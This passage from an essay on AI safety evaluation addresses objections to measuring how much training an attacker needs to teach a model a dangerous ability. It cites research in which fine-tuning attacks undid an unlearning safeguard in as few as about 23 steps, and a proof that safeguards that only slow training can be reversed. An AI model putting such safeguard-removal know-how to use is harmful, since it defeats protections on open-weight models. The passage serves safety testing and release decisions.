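One objection is that the amount of training a model needs to learn an ability depends partly on the method and skill of whoever trains it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs. Against one unlearning safeguard, the attack ran for 510 steps with one training setting and about 23 with another. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing training down.

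Testers can partly answer this by describing the attacker they have in mind, as OpenAI did, and by reporting the least training that any method needed. A more skilled attacker might need less, so the published figure is only an upper limit on the training required. Bringing Quick up to the threshold with 100 examples proves that it is easy to teach, but giving up on Slow after 50,000 doesn't prove that it is hard to teach, because a better method might still succeed with fewer. A low figure is therefore a firm reason to add safeguards, while a high one is a much weaker reason to relax them.

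The measurement is also expensive and somewhat dangerous. Each point on the curve may need its own training run, and the tester has to collect harmful data and then guard the more harmful model that results. Researchers reduce both problems by using small models and harmless subjects such as medicine, but they then have to assume that medicine resembles weapons research and that a trend among small models continues in much larger ones. A cheaper approach is to fix a budget and check whether the model crosses the threshold within it. This gives a yes or no instead of a curve, but that may be enough to decide whether to release the model. Measures that involve no extra training can be fairly cheap. At $282 a run, TasteVal's 42 runs with Opus 5.5 cost about $12,000, although the expert baseline cost far more.

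The last objection, that present capability is more urgent, is right for abilities a model already has. GPT-6 Astra can already break into a hardened network, so there is no further learning to measure for that task. Measuring how much training a model needs is most useful when the model falls just short of a threshold, especially if its developer plans to publish the parameters. A company that misjudges a model on its own computers can retrain it or switch it off, but it can't recall copies of parameters it has published.
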